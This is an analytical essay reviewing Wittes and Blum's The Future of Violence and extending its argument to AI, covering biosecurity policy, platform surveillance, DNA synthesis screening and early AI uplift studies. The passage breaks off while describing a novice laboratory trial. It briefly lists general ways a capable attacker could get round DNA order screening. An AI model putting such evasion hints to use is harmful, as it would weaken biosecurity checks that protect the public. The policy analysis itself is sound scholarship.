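# Wittes and Blum's The Future of Violence and its bearing on AI governance

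## The book's central claim and the cases behind it

*The Future of Violence* (2015), by Benjamin Wittes and Gabriella Blum, is about how governments can keep people safe once private individuals hold destructive powers that only states used to have. Wittes and Blum concentrate on three technologies, networked computers, biotechnology and robotics, and argue that these spread the means of attack so widely that the state can no longer keep its oldest promise, to protect its people, or at least cannot keep it alone. Artificial intelligence is not one of the three, so applying the argument to AI models extends it, and the extended argument can be no stronger than the original.

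Wittes is a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a policy research organisation in Washington. He wrote editorials on legal affairs for *The Washington Post* from 1997 to 2006 and later co-founded Lawfare, a blog on national security law, which he edits. Blum teaches human rights and humanitarian law at Harvard Law School.

### Where the project came from

At the book's launch panel, the Brookings Institution's *Confronting National Security Threats in the Technology Age* (2015), Wittes explained how the idea for it arose. He had been teaching himself about cybersecurity when a request came in for a paper involving biosecurity, which he knew very little about. As he read about both, he found that "the debate was actually the same debate". Specialists in each field worried that more and more people could launch devastating attacks across borders without a state behind them. They also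 worried about the difficulty of finding out who carried out an attack, which they called the attribution problem. Each community thought these problems were unique to its own field, but Wittes began to suspect that they came with any technology that greatly empowers individuals.

Wittes alone wrote the biosecurity paper, *Innovation's Darker Future*, published in December 2010. It opens with a fictional graduate student who recreates smallpox in a university laboratory, infects himself and sets off an epidemic. In it, Wittes used the phrase "technologies of mass empowerment", which he and Blum later carried into the book, for widely available technologies that give individuals destructive power once held by states. He also borrowed the political scientist James Fearon's image of billions of people walking around with nuclear weapons in their pockets, which he thought "only a little bit hyperbolic".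 The book reuses the image as a thought experiment. A *Wall Street Journal* reviewer quoted it as an example of fear-mongering in a Reason post titled *Is That a Nuke in Your Pocket*.

According to Harvard Law School's *A Clear and Future Danger*, Blum's interest in the subject dates from the first targeted killings by drone in the early 2000s, when she noticed that anybody could get hold of this kind of technology, unlike a military aircraft. Blum (2012), in *Invisible Threats*, imagined insect-sized robot "spiders" that let one person kill another from a great distance with little risk of being held accountable. In her opening scene, a spider in the shower might be a real spider, a neighbour's camera, or an assassin controlled by a business rival on holiday in Provence. She named three properties of new weapons that make violence more likely: they proliferate, they work remotely and they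 conceal the user. Wittes (2012), in *Gabriella Blum on Spiders and "Invisible Threats"*, wrote on Lawfare that the essay was part of a larger project the two were working on. The student and the spider both reappear in a newspaper essay adapted from the finished book. There, Wittes and Blum (2015), in *Wall Street Journal Essay Adapted from "The Future of Violence"*, call such scenarios neither especially improbable nor particularly futuristic.

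The book has nine chapters. The first three describe how offensive capability, vulnerability and defence are spreading outward from the state. Chapters four to six rethink the social order, the relations among privacy, liberty and security, and legal jurisdiction. The last three cover surveillance and options for domestic and international governance. Wittes had expected to end with the usual think-tank five-part plan. But Blum kept asking where a state's jurisdiction comes from, and the work became something closer to political theory, which neither of them claims as a speciality.

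### How the argument runs

The book's argument begins with the spread of the ability to carry out attacks. In the 2010 paper, Wittes compared biotechnology with two older technologies that American law had treated in opposite ways. The founders gave citizens a constitutional right to firearms, while the government kept a total monopoly on nuclear weapons, sponsoring the research, keeping it secret and controlling the materials. Biotechnology resembles nuclear weapons in the damage it could do and firearms in how many people can get it.

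Several features make biotechnology hard to control. Scientists developed it openly, in universities and companies and for peaceful purposes, so governments never controlled access to it. The materials are cheap and easy to get, unlike highly enriched uranium. The knowledge is dual-use, since research on how to prevent a disease can also help someone cause one, and a government that suppresses the research to prevent weapons also loses the cures. An attacker may be in another country. The techniques also get easier quickly. In 2002, a team in New York reported synthesising the polio virus, which had taken three years. A year later, another group built a viral genome of comparable length in two weeks.

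Weak attribution makes all of this worse, because the threat of punishment deters only people who expect to be caught. Wittes gave two examples. In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh caused a salmonella outbreak in Oregon, and investigators took a year to realise that it was an attack. After the anthrax letters of 2001, investigators took seven years to build a case against Bruce Ivins, a biodefence employee. He killed himself before any trial, and in 2010 people still doubted that he was guilty.

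Wittes drew up this list with biology in mind, and it fits software well but robotics less well. Austin (2015), in *The Future of Violence*, a review for computer security specialists, points out that ordinary programming tools are enough to produce malware. In the Hoover Institution's shortened version of her essay, Blum describes the flagship effort to build very small drones as having US Army funding and a defence contractor among its leaders. That does not closely match the list's description of a technology developed openly for civilian ends, although the cheap camera drones already on sale in 2012 fit better.

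Vulnerability spreads along with capability, since people depend on the same networks and laboratories that an attacker can misuse. At the launch, Blum said that a country once had to worry about the 192 other members of the United Nations, but by her rough count it now also has to worry about hundreds of thousands of companies and organisations and seven billion people. She and Wittes call this a world of many-to-many threats, in which every person, group, company or state can threaten every other. Blum granted that this was "a very extreme view", the trend taken to its limit, and Wittes said that we do not quite live in such a world yet but are heading there rather fast. The idea that power is diffusing away from states was not new in 2015. In another review, *The Future of Violence*, Uthoff (2015) connects the book with earlier work by Philip Bobbitt, John Robb and Joseph Nye, and considers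 it different because it looks well beyond terrorism.

Defence spreads as well, because private companies and universities own most of the systems that need defending and employ most of the people who understand them. About a year before the launch, for example, somebody hit Lawfare with denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops working. The damage was too slight to interest the police, so Wittes hired Cloudflare, a web security company he compared to a bodyguard. He was grateful to the company but bitterly resented having to pay it. In 2010 he had already outlined a future of distributed security, in which many private and public actors supply protection and government coordinates more than it defends.

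The last step concerns the state, and here Wittes and Blum turn to Thomas Hobbes and Max Weber. Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, held that people hand over their power to a sovereign, which he named Leviathan, in return for protection. Without security, he argued, people can attain none of the other goods of civil life. Weber, the German sociologist, defined the state as the community that successfully claims a monopoly of legitimate physical violence within a territory. Together, their views imply that the state deserves obedience because it keeps people safe, and that it can keep them safe because nobody else within its borders commands comparable force. If a stranger on another continent can do what once took an army, the state is less able to protect people, and its claim to their obedience weakens too. In their publication-day announcement of *The Future of Violence*,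 Wittes and Blum ask whether the premise of the liberal state is on its way to "technological obsolescence".

Wittes and Blum do not fully agree with Hobbes. Blum said at the book's launch that John Locke, who thought the ruler could be a source of danger too, "got it more right". But she is less afraid of Big Brother, the spying state, than of what the book calls Little Brothers, private people or groups able to spy on others or harm them. She said the National Security Agency was welcome to read her email, but her colleagues were not.

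### Three real events, each with one fact changed

The book opens with three hypotheticals, each of which changes one fact about a real event. The first supposes that somebody deliberately caused the 2010 explosion of the Deepwater Horizon, the rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. According to Wittes, much of the federal government worked on that assumption for a time. If the same volume of oil had spilled, it would have been the most significant attack on the United States since 11 September 2001. A private corporation would also have been defending the American coast, because BP did the physical work while the government, in Wittes's comparison, held up scores like ice-skating judges.

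The second hypothetical starts from the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people and injured 17. The sender labelled the envelopes and told the recipients to take penicillin, which suggests he wasn't trying to kill as many people as possible. The hypothetical imagines that he was, and that he used a small drone over a stadium instead of the post. Wittes asked a molecular biologist whether this was realistic. The biologist laughed and called the drone "a wild overinvestment in technology", since cruder means would work as well. Wittes told the story to show how feasible the attack was, but it also makes the new technology look rather incidental. The prime suspect in the real case also worked in biodefence, so the letters are doubtful evidence of what an ordinary member of the public can do.

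Luis Mijangos, the subject of the third case, was a hacker in Santa Ana, California. He infected the computers of women and girls with malware, spied on them through their webcams, and used the pictures to extort sexual videos. The Justice Department's *Orange County Man Who Admitted Hacking Into Personal Computers Sentenced* (2011) gives his sentence as 72 months in federal prison. At the book's launch, Wittes said there were upwards of 200 victims, about half of them underage. Later Brookings research corrected the underage share to roughly a fifth. CNNMoney's *Sextortion is scarily common, new study finds* (2016) reported at least 230 victims, 44 of them under 18. The altered fact in this case is his location. If Mijangos had been in a country that does not cooperate with American police, he might never have gone to prison.

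Changing one fact in a real case is a disciplined way to show that something is possible. The rig, the anthrax and the malware all existed, so the reader has to accept only one invention at a time. The method also shows who would have had to respond, and under what law. It cannot show how often such attacks would happen. Harper (2015) presses this point hardest in a review for the libertarian Cato Institute, also titled *The Future of Violence*. He begins with a drone that came down on a Memorial Day parade in Marblehead, Massachusetts, that year. It hit two people, one of whom had a nicked neck and declined treatment, and the police described the owner as "very apologetic and embarrassed". Harper writes that most people do nice things with technology, and that a greater capacity for evil does not translate directly into evil done. He thinks Wittes and Blum rebuild many institutions on a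 premise they have not established. At the book's launch, Ben Wizner of the American Civil Liberties Union asked why there are so few such attacks if they are so feasible, and Wittes agreed that this was mysterious.

Wittes later counted real incidents for one of the three cases, sextortion. A 2016 Lawfare post introducing his follow-up research reports 78 cases with at least 1,397 victims, and between 3,000 and 6,500 if the prosecutors' estimates are right. According to the Brookings Institution's *Sextortion*, some of the attacks crossed international borders, a detail the book had to invent for Mijangos. Six years after the book appeared, Kathryn Urban called its sextortion examples "almost pedestrian" in American University's *Book Review*. Because most victims stay anonymous, the count is a minimum and not a rate. It is still evidence that a hypothetical can't provide, but it supports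 the least lethal of the three scenarios and doesn't show how likely a sabotaged oil rig is.

### OxOmar and the question of jurisdiction

Blum's example of an attacker abroad is a real case with no facts changed. In early January 2012 a hacker calling himself OxOmar published the details of Israeli credit cards. He claimed 400,000, but the Bank of Israel counted about 15,000 active cards, according to The Next Web's *Everything you need to know about the ongoing Israeli-Saudi hacker struggle* (2012). Two days later he released some 11,000 more, and on 16 January he and another group took down the websites of the airline El Al and the Tel Aviv Stock Exchange.

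Blum told the launch audience that OxOmar was commonly believed to be a 19-year-old Saudi operating from a café in Mexico. In her reading, international law gives some claim to jurisdiction to Israel because it suffered the harm, to Saudi Arabia because he would be its citizen, and to Mexico because he would have operated from there. In practice, this can mean that none of them acts. The legal order still rests on the assumption that each state can police its own territory and has little say over anyone else's.

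The conventional wisdom about OxOmar was less certain than Blum made it sound. The claim that he was a 19-year-old in Mexico came from an Israeli blogger, Amir Fedida, who named him after eight hours of research and said that he was originally from the United Arab Emirates, not Saudi Arabia. Lappin reported OxOmar's denial in *Credit card hacker denies Israeli blogger unmasked him*. An Israeli shopping site that he had broken into traced him to Dubai, according to the International Business Times, and a rival hacker said he was Iranian. It was also unclear where the attacks on El Al and the stock exchange came from, since an Israeli security expert said that many of the computers used were in Israel and that the attackers had taken them over remotely. Nobody established the facts behind the three-way puzzle, but this does not weaken Blum's argument, because a state that cannot identify an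 attacker cannot begin to work out which court should try him.

Israel's deputy foreign minister, Danny Ayalon, asked citizens not to act as vigilantes, but Israeli hackers did so anyway. They published the card details of Saudis who had nothing to do with the affair and claimed to have taken down the Saudi and Emirati stock exchange sites, though the exchanges denied it. Blum saw this as an example of what happens when people conclude that their government can't or won't respond.

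### Can the state catch up?

William Galston, a political theorist at Brookings, made the most searching criticism at the launch. He accepted the Hobbesian premise that everything else depends on security, but had doubts about the use of Weber, whose definition of the state describes an ideal type. No state can guarantee its citizens' safety from one another, so people keep a right to defend themselves, and no state has ever had a complete monopoly of legitimate force. If the monopoly was always partial, a further loss of it is a matter of degree.

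Galston's main objection was that new technologies weaken states only temporarily. A technology may put the state's challengers ahead, he argued, but the state then learns to use it or block it, and the old balance returns. He pointed to Egypt, where the old order had returned within four years of the protests in Tahrir Square, and to China, whose government had seemed perplexed by the internet a decade earlier and now controlled it well. He said people had predicted the end of the state system a hundred years ago, and he expected a recognisable descendant of it to be around in another hundred. He also said the book had a split personality. In the introduction, Wittes and Blum write that new technologies reduce the power of states in relation to their citizens, but some 250 pages later they conclude that "the leviathan is still the best friend we've got".

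Blum had conceded much of this before Galston spoke. She said that technology empowers states too, that they may turn out to gain the most from it, and that who gains more in the arms race was an open question. Pringle, a US Air Force officer, likewise observes in his review, also titled *The Future of Violence*, that the same tools may produce super-empowered states, although he thinks the balance is moving towards individuals. The charge of inconsistency is the easier one to answer, because a state can lose ground to its attackers and still protect people better than any alternative. But that answer makes the book's thesis more modest than its talk of obsolescence suggests.

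Wittes replied to the question of novelty by saying that biologists can now make microorganisms more lethal, and that some serious people think the result could cause human extinction. Galston answered that nuclear weapons could do that too. Wittes agreed, but said those were "in the hands of states", and only a few of them, whereas the ability to alter microorganisms this way was passing to far more people, whom nobody regularly watches.

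Galston and Wittes were partly addressing different questions, since Galston's claim is about where the balance settles and Wittes's is about what can happen before it does. Later recovery helps little if the earlier damage is irreversible. Blum expressed a milder version of this worry in a 2012 essay, writing that offence usually outruns defence, "at least for a time". Harper thinks defences generally follow close behind new dangers, but even he accepts that an engineered disease might do extraordinary damage before they arrive, though he adds that controls on tools and surveillance of the field already exist. Wittes's argument is therefore stronger for engineered pathogens, while Galston's is stronger for hacking and small drones, because a society can survive the first attacks and learn from them.

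Wizner asked Wittes and Blum whether such different dangers belonged in one conversation. Blum agreed that they were very different. She said that she and Wittes had not wanted the species-ending case to dominate the book and cared more about likelier, more mundane harms. That position is awkward because the claim that something unprecedented is happening depends mostly on the catastrophic dangers. The mundane harms have better evidence behind them, but they are also the ones that states have the best chance of catching up with.

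## The case for distributed security and surveillance

If governments alone can no longer protect people, they need more power or more help, and Wittes and Blum recommend both. They want the state to watch more of what happens on shared technical systems, and they want companies, universities and individuals to take on part of the defence. Wittes thinks the common objection that more surveillance means less freedom rests on a bad metaphor.

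### Liberty, security and the scales

*Against a Crude Balance* (Wittes, 2011) argues against the view that any gain in liberty or security must come at the expense of the other. People who hold this view often quote Benjamin Franklin's line that those who give up essential liberty for a little temporary safety deserve neither. Franklin wrote it in 1755 for the Pennsylvania Assembly, which wanted to tax the Penn family's lands to pay for defending the frontier. The Penns had offered cash for defence if the Assembly would admit that it could not tax them. The liberty Franklin meant was the Assembly's right to govern, so he was defending a community's power to protect itself. Austin's review of Wittes and Blum notes that this history reappears in the book's fifth chapter.

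Wittes's main evidence against the idea that liberty and security trade off is a comparison of countries. If the idea were right, the least free countries should be the safest. Freedom House, which rates political freedom, put New Zealand, Uruguay and the Scandinavian countries near the top of its list and North Korea, Somalia and Sudan near the bottom. Wittes asked readers which group they would feel safer in. At the Brookings Institution launch, he used only two examples, saying that by that reasoning Somalia, which has barely any government, should be the freest country in the world and North Korea the safest.

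He called this a gut check and gave no figures on violent death. The comparison is enough to refute the idea that liberty and security always move in opposite directions, but it is weaker evidence against a more careful version of that idea. The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule claim that the trade-off is strict only at a "frontier", where a government has already used every measure that improves both. Wittes replied that any two goods conflict at some point, so the claim is interesting only if governments usually operate near the frontier. Posner and Vermeule think they do. Comparing countries can't settle the question, because New Zealand may be both freer and safer than Sudan and still face a real trade-off over its next wiretapping law.

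Wittes proposed "hostile symbiosis" in place of the scales. He got the phrase from a friend and later learned of a much earlier use in *The Science of Life*, a biology treatise by Julian Huxley, H. G. Wells and G. P. Wells. They applied it to the tissues of a body, which thrive by working together although each would exploit the others if it could. Liberty and security likewise depend on each other, and too much of either can threaten the other.

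The paper's more useful question is whose liberty and whose security a measure affects. One person's liberty and security usually rise and fall together. Catching a violent criminal, for example, makes his potential victims freer and safer and makes him less so. A security measure therefore tends to move both goods from some people to others. The choice is easy when the police know who the criminal is but hard when they have only suspects, which Wittes attributes to their lack of information about who is guilty. Wizner praised the book's discussion of these issues but insisted that some conflicts are real. He quoted Isaiah Berlin's remark that freedom for the wolves has often meant death for the sheep, which is close to Wittes's own point.

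### Policing a platform

Wittes argues that "the proper amount of surveillance to maximize freedom is not zero". His example is the policing of platforms, which are shared systems that many people use and some can abuse, such as playgrounds, airports, the post and the internet. People stop using platforms that frighten them, as many did with the American post during the anthrax attacks. The book's oldest example, described in Urban's review for American University, is the Roman roads. They were built for citizens and soldiers, but they also suited bandits, so Rome had to patrol them. Patrols take away a little of travellers' privacy but give them a road they can use.

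Wittes set four conditions for surveillance. It must monitor the platform rather than a chosen person, aim to deter or stop abuse rather than build a criminal case, treat all users alike, and intrude only in proportion to the threat. Scanning the mail for anthrax spores meets all four, since the machine checks every envelope without reading the letters. Wittes thought scanning internet traffic for malicious code would be much the same, if the public were satisfied about false alarms and safeguards against abuse.

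Wittes's last condition is the weakest, because it depends partly on the public believing that the surveillance is necessary. Frightened people may believe this when it isn't true, and then their acceptance is poor evidence that the surveillance has made anyone freer.

Blum defends state surveillance partly because she fears Little Brothers more than Big Brother. She told Harvard Law School that she was comfortable with surveillance "within bounds" if it protected her from many Little Brothers, who are far less accountable than a democratic government. People already welcome some surveillance, such as credit card companies monitoring their purchases for fraud. At the launch, she added that technology enables people to offend who might not have done so otherwise. Mijangos, the webcam blackmailer, might never have stood outside a woman's window, but a computer let him do something similar from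 a distance. Little Brothers can also censor, as Wittes suggested when he said that whoever attacked Lawfare's website had been trying to silence it.

The strength of this argument depends on how accountable the state is. According to Pringle's review, Wittes and Blum favour letting law enforcement gather the kind of metadata, such as records of who called whom and when, that the National Security Agency had been collecting. The public learned the extent of that collection from a leak, which was a failure of accountability. McNeal, in *Deference, Power, and Emerging Security Threats*, a review essay in the *Texas Law Review*, argues that a more protective security state needs significant involvement from Congress to respect people's rights.

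Wizner raised a different problem, that surveillance can damage the system it is supposed to protect. He said that American and British intelligence agencies had created and exploited weaknesses in communications systems to spy through them. He also said that almost all technologists think it impossible to build a "golden key" that admits police with a warrant and keeps out hackers and foreign governments. A Yahoo executive had asked the NSA's director what the company should do if it built such a key and China then presented its own warrant.

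Wittes's conditions deal with part of this. A back door for investigators is meant to gather evidence, not to protect the platform, so it fails the second condition and his argument doesn't support it. But his defence of surveillance then excludes much of what intelligence agencies do. The distinction is also harder to keep online than at the post office, because a machine can detect spores through a sealed envelope, but a scanner can't read encrypted traffic unless someone gives it access.

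### Guns, bombs and cars

Wittes pointed out in a 2010 paper on biosecurity that biotechnology fits neither of the older American models, the constitutional right to own firearms and the government monopoly on nuclear weapons. At the launch he offered a third comparison, the car. A driver needs a licence, which the state can take away, and must insure and register a vehicle that others can identify from a distance. The driver is also liable for any damage.

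The car is a better model for a useful and dangerous technology, although it has limits. Licensing and insurance mostly deal with careless drivers, and the damage from a crash is small enough for an insurer to pay. Somebody who starts an epidemic on purpose is not careless, and the damage would be too large to insure. Cars also carry number plates that anyone on the road can read, while a synthesis machine sits indoors, out of public view.

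### The options in the 2010 paper

The bluntest option Wittes considered was to ban dangerous research outside classified laboratories. He expected a ban to slow work on vaccines for the diseases that worried the government most, and to do little to stop people who already had the published knowledge and cheap materials. No legal doctrine clearly forbade such a ban, but he thought the courts would soon invent one. He called the ban "a most foolish policy move", except perhaps in very targeted form.

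Restricting publication is milder than banning research, but it faces a clearer constitutional obstacle because American courts are very reluctant to let the government stop a publication in advance. Wittes's example of a dangerous paper was a 2001 Australian study in which researchers looking for a way to control pests produced a more lethal mousepox virus that vaccination did not stop. A security officer who reviewed papers before publication might keep a few like this out of circulation, so Wittes gave the policy a somewhat better chance than a research ban. But foreign journals could print what American ones could not, and scientists also share results at conferences and by email.

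He was more hopeful about licensing. Amateur radio operators need a licence, and he didn't think it onerous to require one of people who alter genes. Licensing would let the government know who was working with what, and it would make unlicensed work a crime in itself. Some people would still work without a licence, just as some drive without one. Licensing would also do little about insiders like the prime suspect in the anthrax letters, a biodefence employee who could presumably have got a licence.

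Companies that make DNA to a customer's specification screen each order by comparing it with the sequences of "select agents", the pathogens and toxins on a federal list. They refuse a matching order unless the customer is registered to handle the agent. This screening doesn't cover laboratories that make their own DNA, so in 2009 Ali Nouri and Christopher Chyba proposed building the check into the synthesis machines, with a list of forbidden sequences that would update itself as antivirus software does. Biotech executives objected sharply. Wittes thought that either kind of screening would stop low-grade amateurs but only inconvenience everyone else, because a capable attacker could use an older machine, order fragments too short to trigger the check, or disable the software. Screening did have a legal advantage, since nobody has a constitutional right to create pathogens.

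American screening rules were still unsettled in 2026. Under the White House science office's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), federally funded researchers were to buy only from suppliers that screen, but the framework did not cover privately funded buyers. An executive order of May 2025 called for a revised or new framework within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one. In early 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would legally require suppliers to screen. The European Commission had proposed a similar requirement in December 2025.

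Wittes also considered going further by having the machines report to the authorities, either when someone tried to make a forbidden sequence or all the time. He found no constitutional obstacle, though he expected strong objections to constant surveillance of research. The reporting would also fail if attackers could buy unmonitored machines abroad, and the data would mean little without information about the machines' users. A scientist handling fragments of a dangerous virus looks harmless if he has published on how to treat it, but much less so if he belongs to the Aryan Nations, a white supremacist group. To tell the two apart, the government would have to run continuing background checks on people it had no reason to suspect.

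For prevention, he preferred a combination of licensing, blocking, monitoring and closer scrutiny of people whose use of the equipment looked suspicious. He called this "more than a little creepy" and far from a cure-all. He also discussed quarantine, which can only contain an outbreak that has already begun. Heavy investment in biomedical research was the only option he thought both likely to be effective and free of serious constitutional doubt.

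### How many alarms would be false?

Wittes knew that such checks would rarely find anyone, but he got the figure wrong. Since 2002 the FBI has had to check people who register to handle select agents. In 2009 an official testified that the bureau had completed 32,742 checks and restricted 208 people. Wittes gave this as about "six thousandths of one percent". The correct figure is about 0.64%, or one person in 157, roughly a hundred times higher. He seems to have treated the fraction 0.006 as a percentage.

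The corrected rate is still low, so his description of the programme as a fishing expedition holds. But neither figure measures how many applicants were dangerous. The law bars several groups, including people with serious criminal convictions, users of illegal drugs and anyone dishonourably discharged from the armed forces. The 208 each belonged to at least one barred group, but most of them may never have thought of hurting anybody.

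An example with invented figures shows why would-be attackers are so much harder to find. Suppose that 1,000,000 people use synthesis machines and 10 of them are malicious. A monitor detects 99% of the malicious users and wrongly flags 1% of the others. On average, it will flag 9.9 of the 10 malicious users and about 10,000 innocent people. A flagged user therefore has roughly one chance in a thousand of being malicious, even though the monitor classifies 99% of users correctly.

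There are two ways to improve this. One is to make the false-alarm rate much lower. For half the flags to be correct, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one innocent user in 100,000. The other is to check everyone flagged a second time. If the second check were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, it would leave about 10 malicious users and 100 innocent ones. But it would need different information, such as what people had published, bought or joined. A system that began by watching a platform would then be investigating 10,000 individuals, which Wittes's first condition was meant to avoid.

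Monitoring can still be useful. Ten thousand checks is fewer than the FBI had already completed on people registering for select agents, and stopping an epidemic would easily justify that many. Whether the checks are acceptable depends largely on what they involve. A phone call to the laboratory's safety officer is a minor burden, whereas police raids on 10,000 laboratories would be intolerable. The example's 99% detection rate is also optimistic, because it is hard to achieve against people who are trying to avoid detection.

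### Defence by the many

Since none of these policies would reliably stop a determined attacker, Wittes expected much of the work of security to move outside government. He did not welcome this shift. He described his views on executive power as "unapologetically Hamiltonian", meaning that he favours a strong presidency, and said that the slogan "Power to the people!" had always made him think of gridlock or mob rule.

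The number of defenders gave him hope. A single scientist could not have stopped a Soviet nuclear attack, but can help develop a vaccine or notice a colleague behaving oddly. The technology that empowers a few attackers also empowers far more people who want to stop them. Wittes (2013), in *Hoover Task Force Short Essay #2*, extended the idea to politics by imagining governments that need their citizens' help to provide even basic security.

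In his 2010 paper, Wittes proposes that the government coordinate these defenders more than command them. It would pay for research on infectious disease and create the legal conditions for private laboratories to do the work. Universities and companies would make screening normal. Manufacturers might put identifying marks in standard pieces of DNA so that investigators could trace a pathogen to its source, much as most colour laser printers leave a hidden code on each page. Researchers would keep an eye on one another. Wittes admitted that this last idea had a poor record, because the Bush administration's programme for reporting suspicious activity had looked like Big Brother. He also admitted that scientists do not tend to think in terms of security.

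One of Wittes's own cases shows the promise and the weakness of distributed security. Larry Wayne Harris, a member of the Aryan Nations, obtained plague bacteria from a private company by writing on the letterhead of a nonexistent laboratory. After the company had shipped the cultures, an employee became worried and called the Centers for Disease Control, and the authorities found pathogens and explosives in Harris's car and home. A private citizen caught what the government had missed, but only after the plague had been delivered. Having more defenders than attackers helps most when a defender is in the right place early enough, because a lone attacker can succeed if defenders fail to notice him once.

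Companies matter here as intermediaries because people use technology through them, and governments can regulate those people through them. At the Brookings Institution, Wittes said that governments increasingly regulate these companies as well as individuals. He called this a profound change in the social contract, which used to have two parties and now has a third, sometimes a foreign one. According to Urban's review, the book's proposals for such companies include requiring manufacturers to build in safety features, as carmakers must fit airbags, and setting legal standards of liability for software. Austin, the security specialist, lists a more drastic question among those the book raises: whether the state should be able to conscript private experts.

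Galston worried about people who can't pay for protection. In parts of Latin America, he said, the rich and powerful rely almost entirely on private guards and so care less and less about everyone else's security. Blum replied that this was "exactly right" and connected it with vigilantism. The objection is strong for computer security, where Lawfare could hire Cloudflare and a poorer website might have gone offline. It is weaker for biology, because a vaccine or a screened DNA order also protects people who paid nothing for it. Distributed security is therefore fairer where the government pays for defences that everyone shares, and Wittes put public money for research first on his list. But he and Blum give no general answer to unequal protection.

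### Cooperation across borders

A country that regulates its own laboratories and companies may only drive attackers, and some honest business, elsewhere. Blum expected powerful states to respond by acting alone more often. They would apply their laws abroad, seize suspects and, at the extreme, carry out more targeted killings. A milder example was the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act. She said that clearing a cheque through an American bank can be enough to bring a foreign bribe under that law. She thought such long-distance regulation would spread, partly because a country that binds only its own firms puts them at a disadvantage.

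Blum also wanted states to cooperate much more, to avoid a "Wild West". They would share intelligence and sometimes let foreign police operate on their territory. They would also help weak states police themselves, because an ungoverned Somalia now endangers people far away as well as Somalis. She told Harvard Law School that a multinational police force was a possibility.

The proposals for international cooperation are the least developed. Urban complains that Wittes and Blum do not explain how international policing could go beyond liaison bodies such as Interpol, and Pringle thinks they put too much faith in international law. Blum's account of self-interest explains why states might want to cooperate, but a state that shelters hackers who attack its rivals has an interest in refusing.

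### Fear and overreaction

Wizner's broadest objection was that a book about terrifying possibilities could frighten governments into doing something worse than nothing. He cited the Bush administration's "One Percent Doctrine", which held that the government must act on a sufficiently severe threat even if it is very unlikely, and linked it to the invasion of Iraq. He contrasted this with how Americans treat car deaths, which numbered at least 30,000 a year. Breathalysers in every ignition and automatic speeding tickets would save most of those lives, he said, but Americans had decided that the loss of freedom was not worth it. He said that nobody weighs safety against freedom in this way after an attack that kills three people or 12. Wizner feared that discussing extinction alongside hacking and drones would produce "the worst politics".

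Wittes called this a very legitimate concern, and Wizner himself praised the book's conclusion for treating overreaction as a danger. But politicians could still use the book to support less measured policies.

Another reason to worry is Wittes's prediction, in his 2010 paper, that the government would act aggressively after a major biological attack whatever it had done before. The paper opens with an imagined scenario of mass quarantines, the sudden classification of published science and scientists being asked to inform on one another. His prediction is an argument for agreeing on modest measures in advance, while people can still judge them calmly. The argument works well for screening DNA orders, which places little burden on honest customers, but less well for data mining, since a programme set up years before any attack would spend those years investigating innocent people.

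## What experiments and incidents show about AI and individual attackers

Screening and monitoring are justified only if there are attackers to stop, and so far there have been very few. At the Brookings Institution launch in 2015, Wizner asked Wittes and Blum why there had been so few. He did not think their scenarios far-fetched, but he said that people already had the means to kill on a large scale and that crude weapons could do more damage than sophisticated ones. Educated members of a Japanese cult killed a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, he said, while separatists with knives killed three times as many at a railway station in China.

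Wizner's own answer was that most terrorists have political goals. He thought that Hamas would undermine its cause by killing millions of people with a disease, and that even ISIS wanted political results. He admitted that this might not explain the behaviour of some religious cults.

Wittes said he had considered a more reassuring answer, that very few people want to end the world and fewer still have the scientific training to do it. Those few, he said, are more likely than most people to do something crazy that gets them arrested first. He also thought terrorists tend to copy whatever worked last time. Suicide bombing went from almost unknown to the preferred method within a few years, after Hezbollah and then Hamas showed how effective it was, and al-Qaeda kept returning to aeroplanes after 2001. Wizner said that if attackers lacked imagination, Wittes and Blum had done a disservice by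 publishing the book. Wittes replied that they had worried about that.

Blum was less reassured, because she expected technology to add new offenders to the existing ones. She pointed out that Hezbollah was trying to use drones and that each recent round of fighting between Israel and Hamas had brought more cyberattacks. None of this had done much harm yet, but she expected that to change.

In his review, Harper objects that having the capacity for evil is not the same as doing it. He adds that people have plenty of incentives to treat each other well, and that laws deter many of those who don't. He also cites Milton Leitenberg, a University of Maryland scholar who argued that official alarm about bioweapons after 2001 had made non-state groups interested in them. If Wittes is right that attackers imitate, public worry about a weapon could give them an idea they would not otherwise have had.

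In his 2010 biosecurity paper, Wittes wrote that there was "no dearth of people" who would like to carry out a mass-casualty biological attack. If the world reached 2025 without a major man-made biological event, he wrote, the likely reason would be that attackers lacked imagination and technical sophistication, not opportunity.

No deliberate mass-casualty biological attack had taken place by the end of 2025. This fits the forecast, but it fits Wizner's explanation and Wittes's later one equally well. The best evidence that skill matters is Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo attack. It had the will and some educated members, but its several attempts at biological weapons caused no mass casualties, and it then turned to nerve gas. An AI model could have given such a group technical advice, but it is harder to see how one would give somebody a motive they lacked.

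### Capable and willing

The expected number of attackers is the number of people capable of an attack multiplied by the share of them who are willing. Suppose, for illustration, that one capable person in a million is willing. If 10,000 people are capable, the expected number of attackers is 0.01, so there is about a 1% chance of there being any. If 10 million people are capable and the same share are willing, the expected number is 10, and the chance that there are none is less than one in 20,000. The long absence of attacks would therefore be poor evidence of safety if many more people were about to acquire the skill.

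The calculation assumes that skill and intent are independent, so that the newly capable people are as willing to attack as the original 10,000, but they might be more willing. Years of scientific training give people a career to lose and colleagues who may notice odd behaviour, and tend to exclude those too erratic to finish. AI could give some of the same knowledge to people without that training.

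The newly capable might also be less willing to attack, because somebody determined to cause an epidemic can already study biology. If they were a hundred times less willing than the original group, the expected number of attackers would be about 0.11 instead of 10, which is still eleven times the starting figure. Nobody knows which correction is larger, and experiments on paid volunteers can't settle it.

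Experiments can measure uplift, which is how much better a person can do a harmful task with an AI system than with other available tools. Early trials, such as those RAND and OpenAI published in January 2024, found no statistically significant benefit from the models of the time. Later trials have tested much better models, and their results depend heavily on whether the participants worked in a laboratory or at a computer.

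### Novices in a laboratory

The largest laboratory trial is reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). (An LLM, or large language model, is the type of AI behind chatbots.) The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off.

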